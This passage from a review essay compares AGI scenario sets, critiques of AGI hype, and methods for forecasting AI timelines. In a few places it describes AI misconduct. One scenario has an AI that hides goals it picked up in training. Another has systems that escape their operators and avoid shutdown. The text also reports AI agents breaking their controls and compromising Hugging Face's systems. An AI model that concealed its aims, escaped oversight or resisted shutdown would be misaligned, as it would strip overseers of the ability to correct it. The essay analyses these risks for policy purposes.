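| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The office combined expert workshops with morphological analysis, much as it had for an earlier set of scenarios in 2023. For that set, 13 of 32 combinations were kept, and experts voted for five of them.

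The first two rows of the table show that scenarios can differ a lot even when AI has about the same capabilities. In Open Frontier, unlike in Slow Burn, freely downloadable systems are nearly as good as the best private ones. Companies adopt them more widely and lay off more people, and criminals can easily remove their safeguards.

### Machines displace workers

In this type of future, machines take over jobs faster than the people who held them can find other work. The outcome depends largely on whether those people still have an income.

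The Millennium Project made this the central question of its Work/Technology 2050 study. According to the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation that published some of the results, the study drew on a literature review, three Delphi surveys and about 30 workshops. The Millennium Project's *Future Work/Technology 2050 Global Scenarios* (2018) contains the resulting three stories:

- In "It's Complicated", four billion of the world's six billion workers have jobs or work for themselves. Another billion work informally, and a billion are unemployed or between occupations.
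- In "Political/Economic Turmoil", leaders ignore the warnings. Only two billion people have jobs or work for themselves, and two billion are unemployed or between occupations.
- In "If Humans Were Free", governments prepare early and phase in a basic income, and people increasingly choose their own work.

The share of people without work is therefore about 17 percent in the first story and 33 percent in the second. Daheim and Wintermann reported in *2050* that experts in one of the project's Delphi surveys thought global unemployment could reach 24 percent or more by 2050. The 24 percent figure is roughly midway between those in the two stories.

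In "It's Complicated", AGI arrives in the 2030s and soon learns almost anything faster than people can, which makes much retraining pointless. Most countries cannot afford a basic income in the 2020s but can by the mid-2030s, because new taxes on robots, carbon and financial transfers raise money and technology lowers the cost of living. The story's narrator calls this "lucky timing", and the whole outcome depends on it. If AGI took the jobs five years before it lowered the cost of living, governments would have to fund a basic income before they could afford it. Kuusi and Heinonen (2022), in *Scenarios From Artificial Narrow Intelligence to Artificial General Intelligence*, point out that basic income had a special role in the study, so the optimism may depend partly on it.

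Moritz von Stetten, who works with the project's German branch, has since reread these scenarios with AGI as the main subject. In the originals, AGI was one of many technologies, alongside synthetic biology and 3D printing. In The Millennium Project's *Anticipating AGI and the Future of Work* (2026), he argues that AGI could create a "self-actualising economy", but only if governments regulate it early and well. Otherwise he expects more inequality and instability. The paper draws partly on discussions with Jerome Glenn and reaches a conclusion close to his, so it updates the scenarios more than it tests them.

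Scenario writers disagree about whether the economy would grow if AI put large numbers of people out of work. In the British Transformation Economy scenario, people who lose their wages stop spending, which cancels almost all the growth that AI would have brought. In Take-Off, unemployment is even higher, but the economy booms because the owners of capital spend and invest.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, uses an economic model to calculate the effects of different rates of automation. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030 and a tenth of a point to unemployment. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, GDP grows by 15 percent a year, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and workers' share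 of national income falls from 60 to 45 percent.

Workers' total pay could still rise during mass displacement, despite this smaller share. If the share falls from 60 to 45 percent, the economy has to grow by a third for total pay to stay the same, which takes slightly over two years at 15 percent a year. Any further rise would not help somebody who had lost her job and received none of it.

Estimates from other economists vary even more. *Global Impacts of Artificial General Intelligence and Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), a literature review, cites Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.71 percent over ten years. It also cites models in which AGI raises GDP by 100 to 300 percent in a decade. The gap is partly because Acemoglu assumed that many tasks would remain hard to automate, while the other models assume AI can do nearly all tasks.

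### Power concentrates, and states compete for it

Power concentrates when one or a few actors gain a lead in AI that nobody else can close. In Transformation Economy, two American companies have nearly the whole market, and much of the profit from automating British offices goes abroad. In Take-Off, the leading companies have merged into a partnership with the American government, which directs millions of AI workers and decides who else may use them.

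A race requires at least two rivals who each believe that coming second would be disastrous. Cass-Beggs and da Mota examine both situations in their scenarios, which grew out of a one-day workshop in Ottawa in March 2025 with about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. They combined five rates of AI progress with two levels of human control and three numbers of leading developers, which gives 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 possibilities, and chose five. Besides the stall, these are:

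- "Precarious Precipice", in which AI is very capable but has not reached AGI, and might do so at any moment.
- "Hypercompetition", in which two or more actors each control a superintelligence.
- "Hyperpower", in which only one does.
- "Rogue ASI", in which nobody controls it.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota consider human control of a superintelligence highly unlikely, at least if one arrives soon. They still included it in two scenarios, Hyperpower and Hypercompetition, because some companies and politicians are counting on it. This was a good decision because the scenarios show dangers that would remain even if engineers made control possible. In Hyperpower, whoever controls the superintelligence could become a global tyrant. In Hypercompetition, a small misjudgement could start a catastrophic war, although the rivals might settle into a stable standoff if their AIs gave them sound advice about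 the benefits of peace.

Scenarios about a race and scenarios about a concentration of power differ largely in timing. A race can end in concentrated power if one side wins, and fear of concentrated power is a common reason to join a race. The British scenarios can also turn into one another, and the Government Office for Science expects the real future to contain parts of several.

### People lose control

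In the most familiar version of this future, an AI has aims that nobody intended to give it, and people cannot stop or correct it. In Take-Off, the leading system picks up such aims during training and hides them. Its operators dismiss the warning signs for fear of losing a race, and put it in charge of critical systems.

People could also lose most of their influence without any AI rebelling, if companies and governments hand AI one decision after another because their competitors are doing so. Cass-Beggs and da Mota call this gradual disempowerment, a term they take from other researchers. It begins in the Transformation Economy scenario, where managers still approve the big decisions but overrule the AI less and less. To the people involved, this would probably look like AI spreading gradually, and they might not notice that they had lost control.

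Scenario writers also disagree about how capable AI must be before people lose control of it. Cass-Beggs and da Mota chose only scenarios with mostly controllable AI for the levels below AGI, reasoning that weaker systems are easier to control. In Open Frontier, by contrast, systems much weaker than a superintelligence occasionally escape their operators, gather resources and avoid shutdown.

Recent events support the second view. *Four Scenarios for AI in 2030* (Snyder, 2026), written for business leaders at the Wharton School, begins with an incident in which AI agents broke through their controls and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These agents were not superintelligent, although one break-in is far from a permanent loss of control.

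### Governments steer the transition or slow it down

In the last type, public authorities set the pace or conditions of AI development and developers comply. Spyros Makridakis, a forecasting researcher, included a mild version in a 2017 article in *Futures*, where he sorted opinions about AI into four positions. The mild version is the view of the pragmatists, who thought regulation, and using AI to assist people, could keep it under control. Optimists expected machines to free people from unwanted work and extend their abilities. Pessimists feared machines would take over the important decisions. Doubters did not believe machines would ever rival human intelligence.

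Makridakis later worked with a co-author and the chatbot Grok to turn the positions into four AGI scenarios in *The Forthcoming AGI Revolution* (2025). In "Utopian Synergy", the benefits are widely shared; in "AGI Dominance", machines escape human control; in "Regulated Progress", there is a global safety council; and in "Developmental Stagnation", there is no AGI.

Unusually for scenario writers, they gave probabilities: 70 percent for Utopian Synergy and Regulated Progress together, 20 percent for AGI Dominance and 10 percent for Developmental Stagnation. They gave reasons for these numbers, such as the amount of safety research, but no calculation. Because the probabilities add up to 100 percent, they exclude every other future, including one like Transformation Economy, in which AI does what its owners want and most of the gains go to a few companies.

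Other figures in the paper are hard to reconcile. In AGI Dominance, AI automates 70 percent of the world's jobs and displaces a billion workers. But 70 percent of the world's jobs is more than two billion, so most of the people whose jobs were automated would have to keep working.

Regulated Progress is about steering AGI. Fewer scenarios have governments hold it back. The Centre for Future Generations describes one in which they do so after a major incident, and one of the two endings of *AI 2027* is a slowdown. Cass-Beggs and da Mota mention a worldwide ban on AGI only as a variant of Precarious Precipice. They think a ban would be hard to maintain but safer than a natural plateau, because nobody would be trying to make the next breakthrough.

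A ban and a natural plateau would look the same on a chart of AI capability, so Hobbs and colleagues list deliberate policy among the possible causes of the stall they describe. The cause would matter a great deal to a government, however, because it could lift a ban but not remove a technical obstacle by law. People living through a natural plateau also could not be sure that it would last, which is why Cass-Beggs and da Mota treat plateaus and continued fast progress as nearly interchangeable.

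### What the sets share and what they leave out

The table compares the main sets of scenarios. Here, "AGI" includes AI that matches most people at most cognitive tasks, although the British scenarios do not use the term for it.

| Set | Horizon | Does AGI arrive? | Main source of differences | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Millennium Project, Work/Technology 2050 | 2050 | Yes, in all three | How well governments and societies prepare | None |
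| Makridakis, 2017 | About 20 years | Only the doubters rule it out | What people believe about AI | None |
| *The Forthcoming AGI Revolution* | Mostly 2040 | In three of four | Regulation, access and competition | 70, 20 and 10 percent |
| Cass-Beggs and da Mota | 2030 | Three of five have superintelligence, and the others stop short of AGI | Progress, control and number of developers | None, though they call some outcomes unlikely |
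| Hobbs and colleagues | 2030 | Only if progress accelerates | Pace of technical progress | None |
| Government Office for Science | 2030, with an outlook to 2040 | In three of five | Six scored uncertainties | None |

Displacement is the most common type. It appears in every set of scenarios about society, but not in the OECD's scenarios, which are about technology. Races and loss of control are common in the sets written for governments since 2025, but less prominent in older sets.

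Surprisingly few scenarios describe a deliberate slowdown, given how often people propose one. The British set deliberately leaves out British government policy so that ministries can test their own ideas against it. This makes sense for that use, but the scenarios therefore show what might happen if Britain did nothing new.

A future in which people safely control superhuman AI and share its benefits is also hard to find in the more systematic scenario sets. The only British scenario with the top capability score has the lowest security score, and in the CIGI set a controllable superintelligence brings a threat of tyranny or war. Utopian Synergy comes closest, but it includes little detail on how anyone keeps AGI under control. A minister could learn more from these sets about what to avoid than about what a good outcome requires.

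Few scenarios describe very capable AI that people refuse to use. The Government Office for Science admits it generally assumed that better AI would be used more widely, and that law, culture or cost could prevent this. Such a future would matter to anyone investing in data centres, and it could spare many jobs even if AGI existed.

The scenario writers also differ in how far they examine whether AGI will arrive at all. The Millennium Project placed it in the 2030s without examining the question. Makridakis and his co-author called it "forthcoming" in their title and wrote as if Singapore were already using AGI to manage traffic in 2025. The British and Canadian teams did better by making the pace of progress one of their uncertainties. Hobbs and colleagues went further. They listed reasons for and against each of four possible paces, such as the rising cost of training and the steady improvement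 in algorithms, and concluded that the evidence could not rule out any of them.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota leave out AGI as a separate stage because they expect it to be brief. They argue that anyone with a human-level AI could run many copies of it at high speed and soon reach superintelligence. The Government Office for Science describes slower progress. In both of its scenarios with roughly human-level AI, AI does a large share of AI research, but shortages of computing power and good data limit the gains. In Augmented Growth, the economy could grow by as much as a third over the 2030s, which would be strong but not explosive growth.

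The teams disagree mainly about whether more researchers can speed up research when each experiment still needs scarce computers, and neither settles the question. A government that used only the Canadian scenarios would not plan for a long period with human-level AI, when it would face many of the hardest questions about jobs and wages.

### What events have overtaken

The OECD's stall scenario was out of date before it was published. Hobbs and colleagues used evidence up to October 2025, and in their scenario AI levels off at software tasks of about four hours. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 passed that level in November 2025, and the OECD paper came out in February 2026. By then, according to the Government Office for Science, METR's estimate for the best models had reached 12 hours.

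In November 2026 METR reported up to 27 hours for public models on a new and harder set of tasks. That is more than half of the two days in the OECD's slowdown scenario for mid-2030. Progress could still stall, but now at a much higher level. The OECD's description of robots remains more accurate. In its stall scenario, robots handle only simple tasks in tightly controlled settings, or work in more complex settings after extensive training and testing for that purpose.

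Precarious Precipice also describes AI agents in 2030 doing what the best agents could already do in 2026, which is to complete coding tasks that take an expert several hours or days. The British team tried to avoid this problem by setting a higher minimum level of AI capability. Even a capability score of 1 means AI substantially better than the systems of mid-2026, so the team's scenarios include a slowdown but no real stall. In Slow Burn, AI in 2030 still struggles to produce original insights, although AI had already overcome this limit in mathematics by autumn 2026.

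The *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, the British Government Office for Science's first set of AI scenarios, says that it was prepared quickly to be ready for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, and warns that parts might soon become dated. One of its scenarios was called "AI Disappoints". The office published the report in April 2025 and had rewritten every scenario by June 2026.

The further ahead a scenario looks, the more likely events are to diverge from it. The Work/Technology 2050 stories include a devastating world recession in 2021 and, in the pessimistic one, average global unemployment of more than 15 percent in the early 2020s. Neither happened, although a pandemic caused a different recession in 2020. The Millennium Project also expected AGI to grow out of systems such as IBM's Watson and national projects to study the brain, but the leading AI companies have relied mainly on large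 language models. Readers can no longer treat the stories as paths from the present, though these errors don't refute the scenarios, since nobody offered them as forecasts.

In the 2025 paper, Makridakis reviewed his earlier forecasts. In 1995 he had predicted remote working and online shopping but not smartphones or social media. In 2017 he expected AI to automate mental work, but he underestimated language models and paid little attention to public resistance or rivalry between countries. He and his co-author concluded that scenarios suit AGI better than extrapolating trends does. This is reasonable, but his 2017 article had these omissions even though it set out four positions.

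### Good, bad and middling futures

The Work/Technology 2050 stories describe a mixed future, a bad one and a good one, and many other sets follow the same pattern. The usual complaint is that such sets teach little, because everyone prefers the good future, many readers will assume the mixed one is realistic, and the outcome often depends mainly on whether leaders were wise.

The Millennium Project's stories are partly open to this criticism. In both "It's Complicated" and "Political/Economic Turmoil", governments set up an online organisation to share information about science and technology and help control their dangers. It works tolerably well in the first story, but in the second it becomes a battleground for information warfare and nobody trusts it. The contrast would be useful if the stories explained why the second version was easier to corrupt, but the main explanation is that the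 second world has worse politics.

The middle story, "It's Complicated", is less mild than the complaint suggests. In it, bioterrorists have killed at least 25 million people over 20 years.

Defenders of such sets can also reply that scenarios are partly meant to help people choose between futures. An expert group at the OECD (2024) described desirable and undesirable futures to look for actions that lead towards the desirable ones and away from the others. The Government Office for Science recommends a similar exercise called backcasting, in which officials must first agree on a future they want in 2030 and then work backwards to the steps it requires.

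The Millennium Project used its stories in this way. Workshops in various countries proposed long-range strategies, and it then ran five Real-Time Delphi studies to assess possible actions by governments, businesses and unions, scientists, educators, and people in culture and the media. Glenn and Stucki argue in *Futurists Create 3 Plausible Futures of Work in 2050* that being ready to take advantage of change is what counts, and that people become ready only by anticipating it. The stories are a reasonable way to start that kind of discussion, but they are less useful for testing whether a particular policy would survive, because almost everything fails at once in the bad future.

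For that purpose, it helps if no scenario is good or bad in every respect. Slow Burn has little unemployment and few disasters but almost no growth from AI, so a labour ministry and a finance ministry could reasonably disagree about it. The Government Office for Science asks officials to decide for themselves which scenario is best for their objectives. Even so, it added Augmented Growth partly to balance the risks in the set with more opportunities, which is close to adding a scenario because it is good.

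Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same capability score but very different results, so something besides technology should explain the difference. Because the two scenarios differ on all five of the other scores, an official cannot tell from this pair whether cooperation between countries or competition between developers would do more to protect British jobs. The office would have to write another scenario that changes only one of those two factors.

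## Futures researchers who question the idea of AGI

Most teams that write AGI scenarios assume it makes sense to plan for AGI, but some futures researchers are less sure. They ask who benefits from talk of AGI and why this future gets so much more attention than others. A few think the phrase "artificial intelligence" is itself a mistake.

### The critical tradition

Sohail Inayatullah, one of the two futurists who wrote about the rights of robots in 1988, places this kind of work in a critical tradition. His *Causal layered analysis* (1998) describes three overlapping kinds of futures research. Empirical researchers try to predict, while interpretive researchers try to understand what different people mean by their ideas of the future. Before asking whether a claim will come true, critical researchers question the categories that everyone else uses and ask who gains and who loses if people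 accept the claim.

In his example, an empirical researcher might forecast the population in 2050, but a critical researcher would ask why anyone is forecasting population growth rather than consumption. The choice matters because worrying about population draws attention to poor countries with high birth rates, while worrying about consumption draws attention to rich ones.

Inayatullah turned this approach into a workshop method, causal layered analysis, which examines an issue at four depths. The first, the litany, consists of headlines and trends, often exaggerated. The second consists of social causes, such as economics and politics. The third is the worldview that makes the problem look the way it does, and the deepest consists of the myths and metaphors that give the worldview its emotional force.

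At a 1993 workshop in Thailand, participants applied the method to Bangkok's traffic. At the level of the litany, the problem was congestion and pollution, and the solution was to hire transport planners. At the level of causes, the problem was too few roads, and the solution was to build more. At the level of worldview, participants blamed Thailand's model of industrial growth and a belief, inherited from colonialism, that cities are better than villages. Their solution was then to spread the economy around the country, and they looked for new images of what it means to be Thai.

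The table shows one way to apply the layers to the sentence "AGI will arrive by 2030".

| Layer | The sentence at this depth | What people might do |
|---|---|---|
| Litany | A headline, perhaps with a steep graph, that leaves readers excited or helpless | Wait for governments or AI companies to act |
| Social causes | AI systems have improved quickly, investors want a date that justifies their spending, and governments fear falling behind | Regulate the companies, or agree on limits with rival countries |
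| Worldview | Progress means more capable machines, and intelligence is a quantity that a machine can have more of than a person | Ask whether other kinds of progress deserve the money |
| Myth or metaphor | A race with a finishing line, or the coming of a saviour or a monster | Find another image, such as a garden that people choose how to plant |

The verb "arrive" makes AGI sound as if it will come whatever anyone does. "A company will build AGI by 2030" is nearly the same forecast, but it reminds the reader that people at the company could decide not to build it.

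The method works equally well on the opposite claim, that AGI will never arrive. That claim comforts many professionals, who may want to protect their fees, and it fits an old belief that the human mind is unique. An analyst who examines only the claims she dislikes will find hidden interests on only one side of the debate.

The layers do not help much in estimating the date. In the table, only the improvement of AI systems is evidence about whether the sentence is true. Inayatullah acknowledged that his method does not forecast and recommended combining it with others. He also warned that people can spend so long questioning a problem that they never design a policy. In his least satisfying workshop, senior managers at an Australian university discussed a cut in government funding and could hardly step outside their usual way of thinking, because their jobs depended on it. Employees of an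 AI company would probably find the exercise just as hard.

### Slaughter's case against technology-led futures

Slaughter (2024), in *Human agency and the technoscientific dilemma*, applied critical ideas to AI in the journal *Futures*. He is the futurist whose work suggested the four layers to Inayatullah. He wrote mainly about generative AI, the kind behind ChatGPT, but his argument applies to AGI too. It has four premises:

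- People mistake technology for the future.
- Commercial interests drive the technology.
- The technological worldview edits out human agency, meaning people's ability to choose.
- "Artificial intelligence" is a category error.

He concludes that people should stop assuming that each wave of high technology improves human life, and that public bodies should use foresight to assess new technologies.

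Slaughter thinks Americans have long confused rapid technological development with "the future", and that marketing makes Silicon Valley's products look natural and inevitable. But someone can expect AGI soon without believing that it will determine everything else. The British government's Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios describe very different societies with equally capable AI. A single technology can also have enormous effects, as Slaughter believes social media has had on elections and public debate, though he would presumably answer that the business model caused most of the harm.

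His evidence about commercial interests is strong. Google collected personal data in secret, and its Street View service was in wide use before privacy lawsuits could stop it. OpenAI later launched ChatGPT without consulting any outside authority. Meanwhile, conservatives had come to see public foresight bodies, such as the US Office of Technology Assessment, as unnecessary.

However, a company's motives do not show that its forecasts are wrong. In Slaughter's own example, the oil company Exxon closed its research division to protect its profits, which affected what the public heard. But Exxon's scientists had already built some of the earliest climate models, and they were right about how much disruption fossil fuels would cause.

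Slaughter thinks people lose agency when they forget that technologies result from choices. Designers, investors and regulators could all have decided differently, and people who see the outcome as inevitable have little reason to demand a say. But much futures research on AGI is about these choices. The Delphi panel rated rules that people could impose on AGI, and in a session that The Millennium Project recorded in July 2026, Jerome Glenn urged governments and civil society to get better at monitoring and regulating AI.

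Slaughter welcomed the international proposals of 2023 but thought most of the people who wrote them either shared the technological worldview or had not noticed it, so they asked how to manage AI and took its development for granted. Few scenarios include a deliberate slowdown, which gives his view some support.

### Is "artificial intelligence" a category error?

Slaughter considers the term "artificial intelligence" a category error, meaning that it puts machines in a class they cannot belong to. He takes this objection from the futurist Jennifer Gidley, who approaches the term from human psychology. Slaughter argues that intelligence is a human capability with many dimensions and no machine equivalent, and he prefers the term "machine learning". He also cites the writer Evgeny Morozov, who thinks that human intelligence combines formal logic with emotion, and that machines can have only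 the logic because they have no sense of history, injury or nostalgia.

The usual reply is that the dispute is about a word. Leonhard (2024), a futurist and keynote speaker, quotes a version of this reply in his slides. According to the passage, AI may well lack "true" intelligence if that means thinking as people do, but this is a distraction when discussing catastrophic risk, because what matters is what AI can achieve. Most definitions of AGI are about performance, so Gidley's objection does not apply to them. A machine that translates contracts accurately competes with human translators even if it has no feelings.

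Slaughter also made claims about performance that have held up poorly. He described machine learning as limited procedures that work within predefined structures, and called the output of language models derivative. By late 2026, AI systems were finding original proofs in mathematics and completing some software tasks that take skilled people more than a day. Someone can still refuse to call this intelligence, but then the word doesn't help predict what machines will be able to do.

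The objection is more useful for other questions, such as whether an AI could deserve rights or care about a patient the way a nurse does. The answers may depend on consciousness and emotion, and good test results would not settle either question.

### What AI practitioners imagined

At least some of the people who build AI expected too little of it, whereas they should expect too much if commercial interests inflate expectations. For *Spectrum of AI futures imaginaries by AI practitioners in Finland and Singapore*, Hautala and Heino (2023) interviewed 35 people who worked on AI or robotics between autumn 2018 and summer 2019. Eighteen worked at companies and 17 at universities, and only six were women. They chose the two countries because both are technologically advanced but outside the main centres of AI development.

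Hautala and Heino asked each person to describe the best, worst and most likely futures with AI. They first arranged each person's three futures on a line from best to worst, whereas most studies of this kind pool the answers at once. They then grouped similar lines, which gave them three ranges.

| Best future | Worst future | Where the likely future falls |
|---|---|---|
| People live alongside AI, which does the routine work, and have time for meaningful lives | AI controls or destroys humanity | Near the best |
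| People and AI make discoveries together in a democratic society | Inequality grows, and people depend on technology and fear it | In between |
| The economy is sustainable, and power is widely spread | A few corporations own the data and control AI | Near the worst |

The people who imagined the most terrible outcome were the most optimistic. Hautala and Heino suggest that these people may be hopeful because they have such a frightening alternative in mind. A simpler explanation is that corporate power already existed in 2018 and a hostile superintelligence did not. The people who worried about corporations were describing their own working lives, and many felt powerless to change them. One founder disliked the industry's concentration but admitted that the best outcome for his firm would be for Google or another giant to buy it.

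Few of the interviewees shared Gidley's view. Only two said clearly that a machine could not possess knowledge, though many thought that really knowing something requires self-consciousness.

The interviewees generally expected AGI, but their estimates of how long it would take ranged from 15 to 300 years. Looking back in 2023, Hautala and Heino concluded that even practitioners had not imagined how fast AI would progress or how quickly tools like ChatGPT would spread. One reason they give is that people outside the leading companies cannot see how far the technology has got. Another is that people who measure AI against human intelligence may overlook progress of a different kind.

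Lack of access cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenAI announced GPT-2, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in February 2019, while the interviews were still under way. Hautala and Heino also did not interview anyone at the leading companies, and people there might have been equally surprised. The finding rests on what interviewees did not mention when discussing good and bad futures, which is weaker evidence than a wrong forecast. The shortest estimate, 15 years, points to 2033 or 2034, so events have not yet refuted it.

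### Deep hype

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that AGI is the subject of deep hype, a long-term pattern of overpromising in which people predict that a technology will transform civilisation at some undefined time. Ordinary hype rises quickly around a new product and usually ends in disappointment, but deep hype can attract money and attention for decades because almost nobody can check its promises in the present.

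Belsunces Gonçalves examined statements by leading figures in AGI and found nine kinds of uncertainty that sustain the promise of AGI. Four concern what AGI means, what it would be used for, when it will come and how it would make money. The other five concern its consequences for governance, the economy, international rivalry, human survival and ethics. He says "sociotechnical fictions" fill the gaps left by these uncertainties. These are imagined technologies that people take seriously because scientists and engineers present them.

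Uncertainty about timing shows how this could work. If AGI is close, investors have to act now and regulators should not interfere, but because it may also be decades away, nobody has to answer for its absence. Vagueness evidently doesn't prevent fundraising either. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion, partly to pursue AGI, and it had reportedly agreed with Microsoft to define AGI as a system that earns at least $100 billion in profit.

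Belsunces Gonçalves thinks fear serves the same purpose as hope, because a company that warns of extinction makes its product sound powerful and itself responsible. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that researchers, too, make many bold assertions with little evidence, including speculative calculations of catastrophe.

The weakness of the deep hype argument is that almost anything counts as hype, including optimism, pessimism, calls for regulation and opposition to regulation. Some of the promises are also easier to check than the definition implies. In 2011, for example, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg gave AGI a 50 percent chance by 2028. Belsunces Gonçalves writes of an "ever-receding" horizon. This fits I. J. Good, who postponed his forecast, but most of the more recent forecasts that Belsunces Gonçalves quotes fall between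 2026 and the early 2030s, so the horizon is getting closer.

He also states that AGI is not technically feasible. His analysis of speeches and funding rounds cannot show this, and the researchers he cites disagree, with some saying that language models already are AGI. The claim is also hard to reconcile with his view that fictions help to bring new technologies into existence, since investors' belief in AGI could fund the research that produces it.

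### A dispute about history

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, avoid saying whether AGI is feasible. They argue that the dispute over whether AI will transform society is mainly about how technology changes over time, and that expertise in computer science cannot settle it. They describe a debate between "transformationalists" and sceptics. Transformationalists think AGI is coming and will change society profoundly; strong ones consider this inevitable and weak ones only likely. Weak sceptics make their own long-term predictions but expect slower progress, while strong sceptics doubt that such predictions are worth making.

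According to Fisher and Severini, anyone in the dispute must take a position on three matters: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead it makes sense to predict, and whether technological progress will speed up. They describe the last one as a contest between innovations and bottlenecks, which are problems that hold up progress until somebody solves them. If *B* is the growth of bottlenecks and *I* the growth of innovations, there are three possible worlds:

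- Stagnation, *B* > *I*: problems multiply faster than solutions.
- Steady state, *B* = *I*: new ideas keep pace with new problems.
- Singularity, *B* < *I*: each innovation makes the next one easier.

One study they cite found that research productivity halves about every 13 years. Research effort would then have to double every 13 years to keep ideas coming at the same rate. Transformationalists can accept this figure and answer that AI will supply the extra effort.

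Both sides have relied too heavily on the curves they prefer. The American historian Henry Adams extrapolated from coal production and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Theodore Modis, a critic of Ray Kurzweil, prefers S-curves, which rise steeply and then level off. In 2005 he expected internet use to level off at about 72 percent, but it has reached about 92 percent in the United States. Kurzweil thinks he and Modis disagree only about when the curves will flatten.

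Fisher and Severini are persuasive about Kurzweil, who extends his law of progress back to the Big Bang, but less so when they say that anyone who thinks AGI is near must believe in continued exponential progress. If present systems are already close to AGI, a few years of steady progress would be enough. A forecaster can also study how the length of tasks that AI completes has grown since 2019 without making any claim about earlier history.

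They also say that the answers to their three questions cannot be proven scientifically. That may be true of the nature of intelligence, but evidence can still make an answer more or less plausible. They cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's argument that AI will not outperform people at tasks without a clear measure of success, because on those tasks it can only learn from what people do. The new mathematical proofs do not refute this argument, since a computer can check whether a proof is correct. But researchers can test AI at management or design, and the results would strengthen or weaken his argument.

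Their best point is that if enough companies and governments believe AGI is inevitable, each will try to build it first, and this competition may help make the belief true. The belief can lead to funding for laboratories and data centres, but it can come true only if AGI is possible.

### Futurists who want more than one future

Futurists who advise clients have a more practical problem with AGI, since the best-known accounts of it end in either salvation or extinction. The Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies asked foresight practitioners in its network what they knew about AGI, how prepared their organisations were, and how the profession should deal with such deep uncertainty. Bugge Holm Hansen and Sofie Hvitved of the institute then discussed the survey's findings at a roundtable with David Jonker, who runs a research centre at the software company SAP.

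In *Seven Questions for Two Futurists*, an interview in the institute's magazine, Farsight, Hvitved says that futurists should focus on the direction of AI development rather than on the technologies themselves. Slaughter would probably approve. But a client deciding whether to train more translators needs to know what translation software will be able to do, and how soon.

The critical tradition's question about who gains also applies to the institute. Its income comes from organisations that want practical advice, and these clients may prefer a moderate future in which their own industry still exists. Avoiding extreme scenarios keeps meetings productive but does not make extreme outcomes less likely.

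Fergnani, who teaches strategy and studies corporate foresight, complains in *Why Public Intellectuals Promote an Overly Simplistic Future* that famous thinkers usually promote a single, emotional image of the future. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, for example, describes in detail how machines could manipulate people, but says little about a good future beyond vague suggestions of global cooperation. Kurzweil describes a good future in detail but says little about a bad one. Fergnani thinks such people are building a personal brand, reacting emotionally, or reading too much into recent events. He wants them to present at least one mainly positive and one mainly negative future, and to explain the chain of events that leads to each.

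Asking for the chain of events is good advice because it gives critics something to examine, but asking for balance is more doubtful. Fergnani compares a fair set of futures to statistics, and says that one tall woman does not disprove that men are taller on average. But an average depends on how common each height is, and he does not weight his futures by likelihood. If one future is much more likely than another, presenting them as equals misleads the public.

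Fergnani does not always follow his own rule. He argues from probability when he plays down the danger of extinction, pointing out that people with a record of accurate forecasts consider it less likely than AI experts do. He also thought language models were unlikely to behave in certain human ways unless somebody programmed them to. The break-in by AI agents at Hugging Face makes that view look too confident.

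### Interests and evidence

Many readers will want to lower their estimate of AGI by 2030 when they learn who profits from the prediction. They can calculate how much to adjust it. Suppose a reader gives AGI by 2030 a 20 percent chance, and then the head of an AI company announces that it will happen. She thinks there was a 90 percent chance he would say this if it were true, and a 60 percent chance if it were false. The announcement is then 1.5 times as likely if AGI is coming by 2030, so she should raise her estimate to about 27 percent.

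Now suppose she discovers that he needed the announcement to raise money and would have made it in either case. The announcement is no longer evidence about AGI, so she should return to 20 percent. She has no reason to go lower, because his motives are not evidence against AGI. She would need evidence about the systems, such as test results, costs and the rate of improvement, to move her estimate in either direction.

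The critics' arguments about power and language are stronger. Companies benefit from a vague definition of AGI, and people outside those companies have little influence over what they build. Both would be true whether AGI was five years away or impossible. Slaughter's proposal for public assessment of new technology would be even more urgent if AGI were close. Critics who insist that AGI cannot be built therefore take an unnecessary risk, because every advance in AI then seems to discredit what they say about power as well.

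## How AI timelines are forecast

Forecasters have four main ways to put a date on AGI. They can ask AI researchers, pool the predictions of a crowd, estimate how much computing power AGI would need, or extend a trend in what AI systems can do. Forecasts made in 2026 range from 2027 to the middle of the century, partly because they are about different milestones and partly because the forecasters disagree.

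### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace and colleagues run the largest surveys. In autumn 2023 they got answers from 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. The researchers asked when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), strictly defined to cover every task, would exist. Some respondents named the years by which they thought HLMI was 10, 50 and 90 percent likely. Others gave the probability that it would exist within set numbers of years. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The average curve reached a 50 percent probability in 2047.

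A year earlier, the answer to the same question was 2060. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, which probably explains much of the change. But Sarma and colleagues report that rewording a question about the same milestone can also move the answer by 10 to 15 years, about as much as opinions moved between 2022 and 2023.

The surveys also asked about the full automation of labour, and the date moved from 2164 to 2116. Respondents were told to consider whether machines *could* do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and to ignore whether anyone would adopt them, although Sarma and colleagues say that this milestone requires economic deployment as well as capability. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task could presumably do every occupation too, and the 69-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is hard to explain. The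 respondents know a lot about AI, but most have no special skill in forecasting, and many had perhaps not thought about either question before.

The Forecasting Research Institute addresses this weakness by returning to the same people every month. Its panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists and policy researchers. It also has about 60 superforecasters, who earned the name by doing unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the survey of April and May 2026, which defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

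- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks.
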